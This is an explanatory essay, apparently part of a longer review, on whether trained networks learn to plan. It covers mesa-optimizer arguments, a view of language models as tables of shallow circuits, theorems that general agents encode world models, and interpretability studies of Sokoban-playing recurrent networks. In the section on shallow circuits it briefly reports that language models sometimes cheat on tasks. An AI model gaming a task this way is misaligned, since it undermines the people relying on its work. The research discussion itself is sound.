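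Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that each kind of situation needs a different response, but the left-hand rule works across mazes without loops. It also assumes that building a search takes about the same effort however varied the world is. To search well, a network has to represent its possible actions, predict their results and evaluate those results, and all of that may be harder to learn in a more varied world.

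A limit on an agent's size may also favour search. A list of turns for a maze with 1,000 junctions takes 1,000 bits, whereas a general route-finding routine has a fixed length. If the limit is tight enough, training might therefore produce a search even if it used only one maze. But a tight limit favours any short program that works, and in a maze without loops, a program that follows the left-hand wall is shorter than a search.

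A network also needs enough computation at run time to search. One that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to search than one that must answer in a single pass. Penalising running time discourages search because it rewards working out responses during training, as in amortised optimization. Developers have used far more computation to train many networks than to run them, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this would usually favour a collection of tuned heuristics, or rules of thumb. Adding a separate search program, as Leela does, also reduces the benefit of the network learning its own.

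Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a search routine through small improvements, and half a search routine may be no better than none. A game proposed in a discussion of the paper illustrates the difficulty. A player starts with a random string of characters and adds A or B on each of ten turns. After every turn, a standard scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a new one. The player wins if the last string, written in binary, begins with 1.

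No known rule of thumb helps, because changing one letter scrambles everything that follows. A player who can calculate SHA-256 needs to try only about two sequences on average to find a winning one. So search beats any known heuristic on some simple tasks. But a network would first have to learn SHA-256, and getting most of the function right would bring it no extra wins, so gradient descent would probably find neither the function nor the search.

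For more ordinary tasks, the disagreement is about how far good performance requires planning. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Critics expected that a large enough set of heuristics would be enough. Leela's network chooses strong moves in a single pass, so good chess doesn't require a search program outside the network. But the quality of its play doesn't show whether the network itself learned to search or relies on heuristics.

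### Language models as tables of small circuits

*Agent-Structure Problem*, a list of writings on Garrabrant's question, includes a March 2026 post arguing that language models are giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. In 2019, its author would have expected any system as capable as the models of early 2026 to pursue its goals relentlessly, and the post starts from the puzzle of why those models mostly didn't.

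The proposed explanation is that training has stored an enormous number of short calculations, or circuits, in the same weights. For each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at one step, the network selects circuits that suit the text so far and combines their results. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so no circuit can carry out a long search, and each token passes only about ten bits to the next step. The author also observes informally that models often seem to try one strategy after another instead of using the details of a failure to construct a better one. When they cheat on a task, the cheating looks like another strategy to try rather than part of a larger plan.

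If this is right, developers might make a model safe by finding and weakening its bad circuits one at a time. The author guesses that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, few enough for thorough training to check nearly all of them.

Readers raised several objections:

- **Memory.** A model doesn't depend on the token alone. At each new position, it can also read internal results that it calculated at earlier positions, which carry far more than ten bits.
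- **Combination.** Simple parts can add up to something very different. Every computer program runs on simple logic gates, and human thought may also come from crude mechanisms working together.
- **People.** Human short-term memory is limited too, and people mostly rely on familiar patterns, yet they can plan.
- **Written reasoning.** A model that writes out its steps can perform a much longer calculation than a single pass allows. The author accepts that this complicates the picture.

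The objection about combination is the strongest, since a planner could itself consist of shallow circuits that propose, predict and compare.

A language model can't be a lookup table in Altair's sense. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 16 trillion bits, less than one for each sequence. The "table" in the March argument is therefore a large stock of heuristics that each apply to many inputs, and a model's size doesn't show whether some of them work together as a search. The ways models fail suggest that they have no planner, but a poor planner might also try one strategy after another.

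*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) also makes the more easily tested claim that a model will succeed at a task only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than a person's. Researchers could test this by comparing performance at chess and at a version with slightly changed rules. If a model did much worse at the altered game and a person did not, that would be evidence for stored heuristics. If the model did well, it might be planning, or its heuristics might be general enough to cover both games.

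## The theorem that general agents encode a model of their world

The wall follower gets out of a maze without storing anything about its layout. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought much intelligent behaviour could work similarly. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot had several systems working in parallel, each linking perception directly to action instead of passing descriptions of the office to the others. On this view the world is its own best model, because a robot can find a chair by looking instead of storing its location.

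Brooks opposed the traditional idea that an AI system needs an objective model of the world in which it tracks individual objects. A historical study with the same title as his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later remark that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all. Model-free reinforcement learning seemed to support him, because its programs could do many tasks without a built-in world model. But a theorem from 2025 shows that under certain conditions a sufficiently general agent must encode a world model.

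### An older theorem about regulators

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator keeps a system in a desired condition, as a thermostat does with a room. The "good regulator theorem" influenced control theory and cognitive science, but Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title states. As *General agents contain world models* explains, they showed that under strong assumptions a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. They counted that set of responses as a model, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state could qualify.

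Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a different version. An observer picks a set of good states and treats the system as an agent whose goal is to stay within them. If the system succeeds, the observer can always attribute to it beliefs that change consistently with what it senses, much as Dennett attributes beliefs to a thermostat.

These beliefs may be trivial. A paperweight has only one internal state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, perhaps that the papers are still underneath. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and add that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system. Their theorem therefore applies very widely, but it doesn't guarantee that a regulator holds enough information to predict the effects of its actions.

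### What the 2025 theorem assumes

In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind define a world model more strictly, as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability is the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees which state it is in, takes a goal as input, and always makes the same choice when given the same goal and history.

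A goal consists of sub-goals such as "reach the kitchen eventually" or "be in the next room after this step". The tester can arrange sub-goals in sequence and join alternative sequences with "or". The *depth* *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Reaching the kitchen may take a thousand time steps, but it counts as one sub-goal.

The agent must come close to the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth *n*. If its *failure rate* is *δ*, it achieves each of these goals at least (1 − *δ*) times as often as the best possible agent. For example, if *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training.

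### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose a maze has a slippery junction. A robot that steps north from it reaches the next square with probability *P* and otherwise slides somewhere else. A tester who can't look inside the robot gives it this goal:

- *either* turn left now, and later reach the north square at most *k* times in 10 attempts,
- *or* turn right now, and later reach it more than *k* times in 10 attempts.

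The first turn commits the robot to one of the alternatives. After each attempt it can always get back to the junction, so its chance of success depends only on *P*. The probability of exactly *r* successes in *N* attempts is

*N*! / (*r*! (*N* − *r*)!) × *P*^*r* (1 − *P*)^(*N* − *r*)

Adding these probabilities gives the best possible chance for each turn. If *P* is 0.7, the chances are:

| *k* | Turn left (at most *k*) | Turn right (more than *k*) |
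|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A robot that always takes the better alternative turns right when *k* is 6 and left when *k* is 7. The tester sees the choice flip at 7 and estimates *P* as 7/10. The tester can find the flip with about four questions by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. The tester needs to see only the robot's first turn, so the robot never has to carry out the attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

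An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong value of *k*, but that value will be close to the right one. With a failure rate of 0.4, it could still turn right when *k* is 7, because 0.38 is just over 60% of 0.62. It could not turn right when *k* is 8, so the tester's estimate would be 0.8 at worst.

### How accurate the model must be

The expected number of successes in *N* attempts is *NP*, with a standard deviation of √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). Richens and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that the flip lies within 1/√(1 − *δ*) standard deviations of *NP*. Dividing by *N* turns this into a limit on the error in the estimated probability. Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for getting to the junction and one for the result, and the first turn uses one more, so *n* = 2*N* + 1. The error is therefore at most

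√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

With *P* = 0.5 and no failures, this is √(0.5/(*n* − 1)), which gives 0.1 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201. Halving the error takes about four times the depth. These figures are conservative, because when an agent never falls short of the best possible rate, the flip is within one success of *NP*. At a depth of 51, where there are 25 attempts, the error is therefore at most 0.04.

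Even a poor agent must encode an accurate model if it stays within its failure rate on deep enough goals. With *δ* = 0.9, the agent needs only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet the limit on the error still falls to 0.1 at a depth of 501. After so many attempts, one alternative usually has almost no chance of success, and an agent that chose it would fall short of even that tenth.

The theorem still allows an agent to miss rare events. If a trapdoor opens 1% of the time, the limit on the error at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat the trapdoor as if it never opened. But if every move in a maze has only one possible result, each *P* is 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

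A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve with their next step. We can infer nothing about any individual transition probability from their choices. Suppose a robot has two buttons and its goal is to light a lamp immediately. Pressing the first button is optimal whether both buttons work 1% of the time or both work 99% of the time. To choose optimally, the robot needs to know which button is at least as good as the other, but not how good either one is. The agents in the first theorem therefore need a world model because their goals combine several steps.

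### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The tester's questions compared a run of successes with a run of failures. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

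| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Asking about deeper goals helped at first and then made little difference, presumably because the remaining errors were in what the agents had learned.

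But the experimenters had built a world model into these agents. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions, while the recovery procedure used only the choices. The experiment shows that a tester can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it is not evidence that agents without a built-in model develop one.

### Information that the agent may never use

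The theorem is about the agent's policy, not how the agent computes it. Suppose the engineer with the paint prepares a separate instruction for every goal the tester might set. Given the goal with *k* = 7, the robot looks up the instruction and turns left. The tester can recover the probability 0.7 from the robot's choices, although the robot never calculates with a probability. For a complex world, this table would be too large to store, but it would meet the theorem's conditions.

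The tester also does part of the calculation, by finding where the agent's choices flip and dividing by ten. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The goals in the proof have no deadline, so the robot doesn't need to find a good route. After its first turn, it could wander at random until it happened to reach the junction and step north. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* points this out for a robot that can't see where it is. Only the first decision requires any knowledge. A time limit would change the best behaviour, and the theorem might then no longer hold.

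Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. They are right that a finished agent meeting their conditions must encode the information in a world model, but model-free training could supply that information without anyone designing a model. The theorem also doesn't refute Brooks. It doesn't apply to his office robots, which did not accept arbitrary goals, and even a general agent could spread the information across many parallel systems instead of keeping it in a central model.

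### Changing the world instead of the goal

Two of the four, Richens and Everitt, had proved a related theorem in 2024. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises it as showing that an agent that performs well across a wide enough family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate *causal* model. Such a model represents what causes what, as well as what follows each action.

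Suppose that when the robot steps on a pressure plate in the maze, a lamp lights and a door opens at the same moment. The lamp might trigger the door through a light sensor, or the door might switch on the lamp. The robot can open the door without any information about which is true, because stepping on the plate produces both results either way. But if someone removes the bulb, the plate will no longer open the door if the lamp was the trigger. Adapting to changes in the world therefore takes more information than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

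Nayebi notes that the theorem also doesn't guarantee knowledge of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the robot steps north and slips. A complete set of transition probabilities gives the chance of slipping on a step east, but not whether the robot would have slipped if it had stepped east on that occasion.

### Weaker assumptions and a criticism

Later work has relaxed several of the conditions. Nayebi requires good performance only on average across the tester's goals, which helps to explain why the recovery procedure worked on agents that failed some goals completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers agents that choose at random, as long as *δ* is below one half. Without that limit, a robot could toss a coin for every either-or goal and achieve at least half the best success rate while revealing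 nothing about *P*. The same paper shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough to recover the model, so the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether real agents can meet the original requirement. They prove that no imperfect agent that chooses using only the current state and the goal can keep to a fixed failure rate on goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that achieves 99% of the best success rate on each sub-goal may achieve only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the best rate on a sequence of 100. The 2025 theorem still holds because it sets a maximum depth, but an agent may fail to meet the theorem's condition at the depths needed for an accurate model.

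Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. A delivery robot might then earn a certificate for using the lift even if it knew nothing about the basement. This seems closer to how real agents succeed. However, their algorithm can certify an agent's knowledge of a transition only if the tester already knows the transition's true probability.

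### Models hidden in stored values

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recovered world models from agents that had no built-in one. They trained the agents with a form of Q-learning, which stores a value for each move. It uses experience of where moves lead to adjust these values to satisfy the Bellman equation, under which a move's value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the place it leads to. They then ran the calculation in reverse, searching for the destinations that best fit the stored values.

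Suppose a robot has learned to reach either cheese or water, with a discount factor of 0.9. For the cheese, a certain move has a value of 0.81 and brings no immediate reward, so it must lead to a square worth 0.81/0.9 = 0.9. Two squares have that value because they are equally far from the cheese. For the water, the same move has a value of 0.729, so it must lead to a square worth 0.81. If only one of the two squares has that value for the water, the move must lead to that square.

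In one experiment, an agent learned to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to any of four positions. Its stored values were inaccurate, but the model recovered from them predicted the arm's movements almost perfectly. Across networks of different sizes, agents that performed better also had more accurate models. The method needs access to the stored values, and the experiments didn't include very large environments. But the results show that model-free training can leave an agent with detailed information about how its world works.

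The experimenters then trained new policies entirely within the recovered model. These policies could bring the arm's joints to chosen speeds almost as well as possible, although the original agent had been rewarded only for positions. That agent still chose its movements by comparing the values its network calculated. The model became useful for controlling speed only after the experimenters had extracted it and trained new policies with it.

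## Plans found inside Sokoban-playing networks

Letcher and colleagues recovered world models from agents that held detailed information about their surroundings, but nobody showed that the agents used this information to plan. The clearest evidence that a network can learn to plan without a built-in world model comes from networks trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square on the far side is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there permanently, and a box at the entrance to a corridor may block access to everything beyond it.

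Suppose a target lies at the entrance to a dead-end corridor, with a box right beside it. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward. But if another box and target lie at the far end of the corridor, the player can no longer reach them, and the level can no longer be solved. The right first push therefore depends on something that may be a dozen squares away.

### Better play with more time

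In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using only reward. The network earned points for putting boxes on targets and a large bonus for finishing the level, and it received a small penalty for each step. It had no explicit world model. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* uses that term for both a simulator and a network architecture that imitates planning with a simulator.

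The network, which Guez and colleagues call a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is *recurrent*, meaning it carries some of its activations over from one step to the next. Its layers keep the shape of the board, so each square of the warehouse has its own activations in each layer. The version that most later work examines has three such layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each pass through the layers is called a *tick*.

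They took what they called a "behaviourist" approach and asked whether the network had the abilities one would expect of a planner: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data, and making good use of extra time. They defended this approach by asking whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitated a planning program almost perfectly, just because of how it works inside. That is a fair argument if we only want to know how well the network will play. But such a network might look like a planner only until conditions change, as the arrow follower does until someone moves the exit.

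After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels not used in training. A ResNet, a standard network for image recognition, solved 96%. Three networks whose designs imitated forward simulation, tree search and a step-by-step calculation of values solved 84%, 57% and 56% respectively. A design that matches the task can still help early in training. In a simpler game of finding a way through a grid of obstacles, the network built to calculate values solved 80% of levels after a million steps, while the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC was slightly ahead.

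The most suggestive result came from giving the network extra time to compute before its first move. The experimenters showed it the opening position several times and ignored the moves it chose. It then solved considerably more levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a network of the same design and found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the solve rate by 4.7%. The benefit was larger on levels with long solutions. On levels where placing the first box too soon can block the rest, the network without extra time placed it about four steps too early.

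The network also sometimes delays by walking the player in a circle before pushing a box. According to *Pacing outside the box*, a shorter account of the same replication, a network that has been given thinking steps often finds the solution during them and carries it out straight away. To check whether the circles served to gain time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network that paid a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The player then stood still for more of these delays, but their total length did not change. The network had apparently learned to gain time rather than to reach a new position.

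A fixed rule of thumb would not improve with time in this way. A recurrent network that does improve might be planning, or it might just need several ticks for information to cross the board before its rules of thumb can work properly. To tell which, researchers have to look at what the network computes during the extra ticks.

### Arrows on the squares

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC for 250 million steps, until it solved 97.3% of new levels, and used probes to look for plans in it. They guessed that a network with a place for each square would plan square by square, so they probed for two facts about each one:

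- **Agent approach direction.** Will the player step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction will it come next time?
- **Box push direction.** Will the player push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction will the next push go?

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the player does later, so the experimenters could label the squares only after the episode ended. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

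"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and seldom gives that answer wrongly. They averaged it over the five answers, and a perfect score is 1. The table shows the scores for probes reading the network's last layer and for comparison probes reading the board.

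| What the probe reads | Player's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The board at the square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations in a 3×3 patch | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| The board in a 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The network has computed something that a simple probe can't extract from the nearby board. Using a wider patch helps the comparison probes a lot but the other probes only a little, so the network seems to store the information about each square at that square.

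Together, the answers for all the squares look like the arrows that the engineer painted for the arrow follower, and they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. But the network produces these arrows itself, in the first few steps of each level, on boards that no engineer has seen.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the player's move a given number of steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the ones that read single squares, but they predicted moves only slightly better from the network's activations than from the board. This ruled out the possibility that the network stored its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right.

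### Watching a plan change

If the arrows are a plan under construction, they should improve as the network computes. Bush and colleagues gave the network five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) and read the arrows after each tick. Across 1,000 episodes, the arrows matched the player's later behaviour more closely as the ticks passed.

A better match shows that the network was settling on what it would do, but it could settle on a bad plan. The experimenters therefore built levels like the corridor described above, where the obvious first push is a fatal mistake. The longer the corridor, the more thinking steps the network needed before it could solve at least half of the levels:

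| Length of corridor | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

In the longest corridors, the early arrows sent the player straight into the nearby box. Over the following ticks, a path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the arrows at the nearby box changed and the player pushed that box out of the way. The delay grew with the distance the path had to cover, which is hard to explain by a rule of thumb that just needed time to take effect.

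Other examples bear on whether the network evaluates its plans. In some levels, the arrows first led a box along a short route that was impossible because the player could not get behind the box. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced the short one. In others, the arrows led two boxes to the same target until one path switched to another target. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route mid-episode, the arrows moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to it in only some levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may stop looking for a better route once it has a complete one.

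The network even produced paths from boxes to targets on boards with no player, which never appeared in its training. These are selected examples, so they show that such corrections happen but not how reliable they are.

### Steering the player onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues changed the arrows to test whether they guide the player. They designed 25 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting the levels made 200 of each kind. When the arrows were left unchanged, the network took the short route.

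The intervention used the directions the probes had learned. At every step, the experimenters added the direction for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route, until the player or the box had set off along it. They counted the intervention as successful only if the player solved the level by the long route.

Adding the probes' directions at the last layer succeeded in 98.8% of the levels about the player's path and 80.6% of those about the box's. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The 27.8% is only a rough baseline, because it averages five sets of random directions that gave very different results, but the probes' directions did far better. For the box, the success rate was lower in the earlier layers, at 56.2% in the first and 72.7% in the second.

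Much of the effect on the player's path came from marking the short route with "never". Without that marking, the interventions worked less often, especially for the player's path, where the drop was much larger than for the box's. The intervention could therefore be seen as putting up an imaginary barrier. Even then, the network would still have to find the other way round, and the arrows the probes decoded after four steps did show the long route.

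A further experiment gives better evidence, because the intervention improved the network's play, whereas clumsy interference usually makes a network play worse. Bush and colleagues made 200 more levels with corridors, none of which the network could solve without thinking steps. Adding a single arrow that led the player into the corridor, or one that moved the first box aside, allowed the network to solve many of them, much as extra time did.

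In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested the arrows on ordinary difficult levels instead of specially designed ones. They could read the boxes' movements about 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When they tried to change a box's next push, they succeeded in 49% of attempts on average. The success rate was 82.5% if they counted every case where at least one of the other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. Many failures were pushes that would have left a box stuck against a wall. When they stopped interfering, the network usually went back to a better plan. It may have been rejecting bad plans, but they point out that they had changed only one square, so the activations at other squares still contradicted the new arrow.

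The arrows appear early in training. Bush and colleagues examined the network after every million steps for the first 50 million and found that the information about future moves had largely developed by the end of that period. The versions with more accurate arrows also gained more from thinking steps. This correlation doesn't prove that better arrows caused the larger gains, but we would expect it if the network used the extra time to improve its arrows.

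### How the network builds a path

Probes show what a network represents, but not how it computes those representations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of that computation in the network's weights.

Each layer of the DRC has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. The researchers examined all 96 channels and found that 59, which they named *path channels*, store future moves. In a path channel for pushing boxes down, a high number at a square means a box on that square will go down. Anyone can read the plan directly from these channels, without a probe. Of the other 37, some mark targets or pass along the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

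To test this division, the researchers erased the values that a group of channels carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recalculate them from the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, and erasing the others reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of them, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The network therefore relies heavily on moves stored at earlier steps, though the 10.5% drop shows that the division between the two groups isn't exact.

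Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves ten to fifty steps ahead, so the network can plan for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times. A distant channel holds the second push until the player has made the first, and then the second push moves to a near channel.

The network builds its paths with *kernels*. A kernel is a small grid of weights, here 3×3, that the network applies at every square to calculate a new number from that square and its eight neighbours. Four processes do most of the work:

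1. **Starting.** Kernels that read the board put the first arrows next to boxes and targets.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels copy an arrow to the next square along. In the "down" channels, one kernel extends a path downwards from a box, and another extends it upwards from the target. Separate kernels let a path turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.
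3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels that extend a path also carry these numbers back along it, which erases a route that has run into a wall.
4. **Competing.** At each square, the near channels for different directions reduce one another's values, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest.

The researchers checked the pruning on a 20×20 level where the path back from the target runs into a dead end. Normally the negative value at the wall travels back to the last junction, and a path then grows in the other direction. When they forced the value at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They then made the same change in cases from 512 levels where a negative value seemed to be erasing a path. This preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for the distant channels and 48.9% for the near ones. The figure for the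 near channels may be lower because their negative values also come from the competition between directions.

### One board by hand

A small example shows how the four processes fit together. The box starts on square 1 and the target is square 9. Open floor surrounds squares 1 to 9, so the player can always get behind the box.

| 1 (box) | 2 | 3 (wall) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 (target) |

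In simplified form, the network would proceed as follows:

1. It marks square 1 with both "down" and "right". It also marks square 8 with "right" and square 6 with "down", because either of those pushes would put a box on the target.
2. The paths grow by one square. "Down" spreads from 1 to 4, and "right" spreads from 1 to 2. Working backwards from the target, "right" spreads from 8 to 7. "Down" can't spread from 6 to 3, because 3 is a wall and has a negative value.
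3. The two halves of a route now meet. A box on 4 goes down to 7, where the arrow leads right, to 8 and then 9. Meanwhile the wall's negative value spreads to 2 and cancels the "right" there.
4. The negative value reaches square 1 and weakens "right", while the completed route strengthens "down".

Suppose "down" now has a strength of 0.8 at the box's square and "right" has 0.5, and each loses half the other's strength at every tick. After one tick, "down" is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 and "right" is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. After another, "down" is 0.5 and "right" is below zero. The plan that remains is down, down, right, right. The route through 2, 5 and 8 is just as short, but it has two turns instead of one, so its arrows spread more weakly.

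Without the wall, going right first would be equally good. On a board like that, the real network selected the route that goes down first, because its "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than its "right" channels do. When the researchers cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active.

In normal play, short routes win because they connect sooner. The network in the example never counts the squares in a route. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two unfinished paths already in its channels, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each path needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger values. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter path.

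### Boards larger than any in training

The network trained only on 10×10 boards, including the walls round the edge. The same kernels apply at every square, so they should also work on a larger board. But the last part of the network, which turns the channels into a move, has a fixed size, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the channels. The probe's move matches the original part's 77.9% of the time.

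With this change, the network solved some levels several times larger than those in training, but it failed on simple ones that needed very long paths. On a 40×40 board, the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares, so the two halves of a route never met. The researchers knew which kernels extended the paths, and they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2. The values then lasted longer, and the network solved the level. The larger weights also let it solve zigzag levels up to 25×25, compared with 15×15 before.

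The main text of the paper gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed account reports success with 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4, unable to abandon a bad path. The method therefore works only within a narrow range, and it failed on still larger boards. The result still supports the description of how the network works, because a table of responses to 10×10 boards would not cover a 40×40 board, and no single adjustment would make it do so.

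### Whether this is planning

There is strong evidence that the network meets two of Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning. It forms sequences of future moves, and changing those sequences changes what the player does.

Whether the network evaluates its plans is less clear. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from *searching*, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and they could not train a probe to read a plan's value. Extra time also did not help the network more on levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine many positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

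The later study partly changes that picture. Two routes can be active at the same time, and the competition between them is a kind of comparison. The strengths also function partly as a value, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But the network compares routes square by square and doesn't add up the penalties along each one, even though every step in training carried a penalty.

Like the network, the map searcher worked locally. It numbered the squares of its maze one at a time, outwards from the entrance, and did not list and score complete routes. The network spreads arrows from both ends and removes the ones that lead into walls. Anyone who counts the map searcher as a planner has good reason to count the network too. The network's trained weights store how a push moves a box, which is the same on every board, but it works out a new route for each board.

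Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that the network is a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. That conclusion depends on whether the network represents an objective explicitly. The network favours open paths between boxes and targets, but many kernels contribute to that preference, and no single part of the network scores a finished plan. Someone who reads the definition strictly could reasonably reject the label and still accept that the network plans.

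The explanation also doesn't cover what determines when the network leaves one box to work on another. Moving the player by a single square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can switch the network to a different plan for no apparent reason.

Sokoban suits this method unusually well. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and a push has the same effect everywhere. The DRC has a position for every square, and its kernels reach one square in each direction, which is how far a push moves a box. It also repeats its layers, so it can use the same extending step for a path of any length. A network that can extend paths by only a few squares can already solve the easier levels, so a partial search routine is probably useful, and gradient descent could build the rest gradually. The competition between directions had taken shape after 19 million of the two billion training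 steps. Training can therefore produce a planner when the task and the network's design favour one, but we can't tell from one favourable case how often it will do so elsewhere.

### Other networks and other games

The findings do hold for other networks of the same kind. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs, each starting from different random weights. They found path channels and extending kernels in all of them, and competition between directions in most.

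Bush and colleagues tested networks of different shapes. One with a single layer and nine ticks per move solved 84.9% of new levels, and one with nine layers and a single tick per move solved 94.2%. Both had readable arrows that improved with extra time, and both responded to interventions. But five thinking steps helped the single-layer network solve only 0.8% more of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% more for the nine-layer network.

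A ResNet is a harder test because it has no memory from one step to the next and doesn't repeat its layers. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 blocks of layers. The arrows for boxes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how to get the player behind them. Interventions could also steer the network. But in two of the four levels shown, the arrows had not formed a working plan by the tenth block. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found a plan that influenced behaviour in a ResNet, but they could not replicate their other main findings there. A ResNet still keeps the layout of the board, so these results don't show what a network without that advantage would learn.

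Evidence from other games is thinner. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results from a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the player as it eats food in a maze. Like Sokoban, Mini PacMan is played on a grid with the whole board in view.

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents in a much less tidy setting, a simulated world called ForageWorld. The world is a 96×96 grid, and the agent sees only the 9×11 area around it. The agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food runs out in one place and becomes available in another, and every episode has a new layout. The agents were recurrent networks with 512 units, trained by reward without a world model, and their memory was not arranged as a grid matching the map.

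The agents first explored in widening loops and later went back to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. A network without memory did much worse. A linear decoder could use an agent's activations to predict, better than chance, where it would be 50 to 100 steps later.

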